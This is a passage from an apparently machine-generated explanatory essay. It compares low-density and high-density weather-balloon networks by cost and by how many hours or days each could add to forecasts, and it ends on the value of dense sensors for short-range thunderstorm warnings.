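In the low case, each balloon would keep moving up and down to measure the whole depth of the layer. In the high case, there would be enough balloons for each to stay at one height, about 1.4 km from its nearest neighbours in every direction. About one long flight in three would hit a balloon if nobody steered around them, so the high case would also need a reliable way to keep balloons away from aircraft.

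No plausible budget could pay for balloons spaced 100 metres apart. Even if each balloon cost $100 and lasted three months, the 5 trillion needed would cost about $2,000 trillion a year, some 17 times the world's economic output.

### How much of the forecast each case buys

For the largest weather systems, the low case might come close to cutting initial error by 90 per cent, which would capture nearly all the available gain of four or five days. Suppose a balloon's wind reading typically differs from the average wind around it by 2 metres per second, because of instrument error and local gusts. A weather system 1,000 km across would contain about 820 balloons. If their errors were independent, averaging the readings would reduce the error in the system's wind to 2/√820, or about 0.07 metres per second. If forecasters now know that wind to within about 1 metre per second, the error would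 fall by more than 90 per cent.

The calculation is optimistic for smaller systems. A system 300 km across would contain only about 74 balloons, which gives an error of 0.23 metres per second. The calculation also fails if the balloons share an error larger than about 0.1 metres per second. Present forecasts would gain fewer days than a perfect model would, because their models would still have errors.

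The high case costs a hundred times as much as the low case and adds very little at that range. By the rule behind the first table, measuring everything too small for the low case to detect would extend the forecast by about 3.6 hours, and the high case would gain about three of those hours. Judt estimated that knowing every scale of motion would add up to two days, but even that would be a poor return on $720 billion a year.

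Intelligence can reduce the cost of measuring this densely, through sensors that drift less, balloons steered to where errors are growing, and satellite orbits that leave fewer gaps. Its largest contribution may be better data assimilation, which needs no new instruments and could add about four days to forecasts if Craig and Selz are right. Both this gain and the one from more sensors come from a more accurate starting state, so they overlap and wouldn't add up to eight days.

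Cleverer engineering increases the number of sensors much more than it reduces the spacing between them. Between the low and high cases, the cheaper, more durable design supplies 43 times as many balloons for the same money, but in a given volume that brings them only 3.5 times closer together. Cleverer engineering also can't make a small dish resolve fine detail from high orbit, collect more sunlight than falls on a panel, or slow the growth of errors in the atmosphere.

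The high case would be much more useful for local forecasts over the next hour or two. Sensors 10 km apart can barely detect a cluster of thunderstorms 20 km across. Sensors 1 km apart would also detect the smaller motions, which could make the cluster predictable for about 73 minutes, according to the turnover-time rule. People in a tornado's path could use that time to reach shelter, and a country could get this benefit by installing dense sensors only over the areas where such storms are common.
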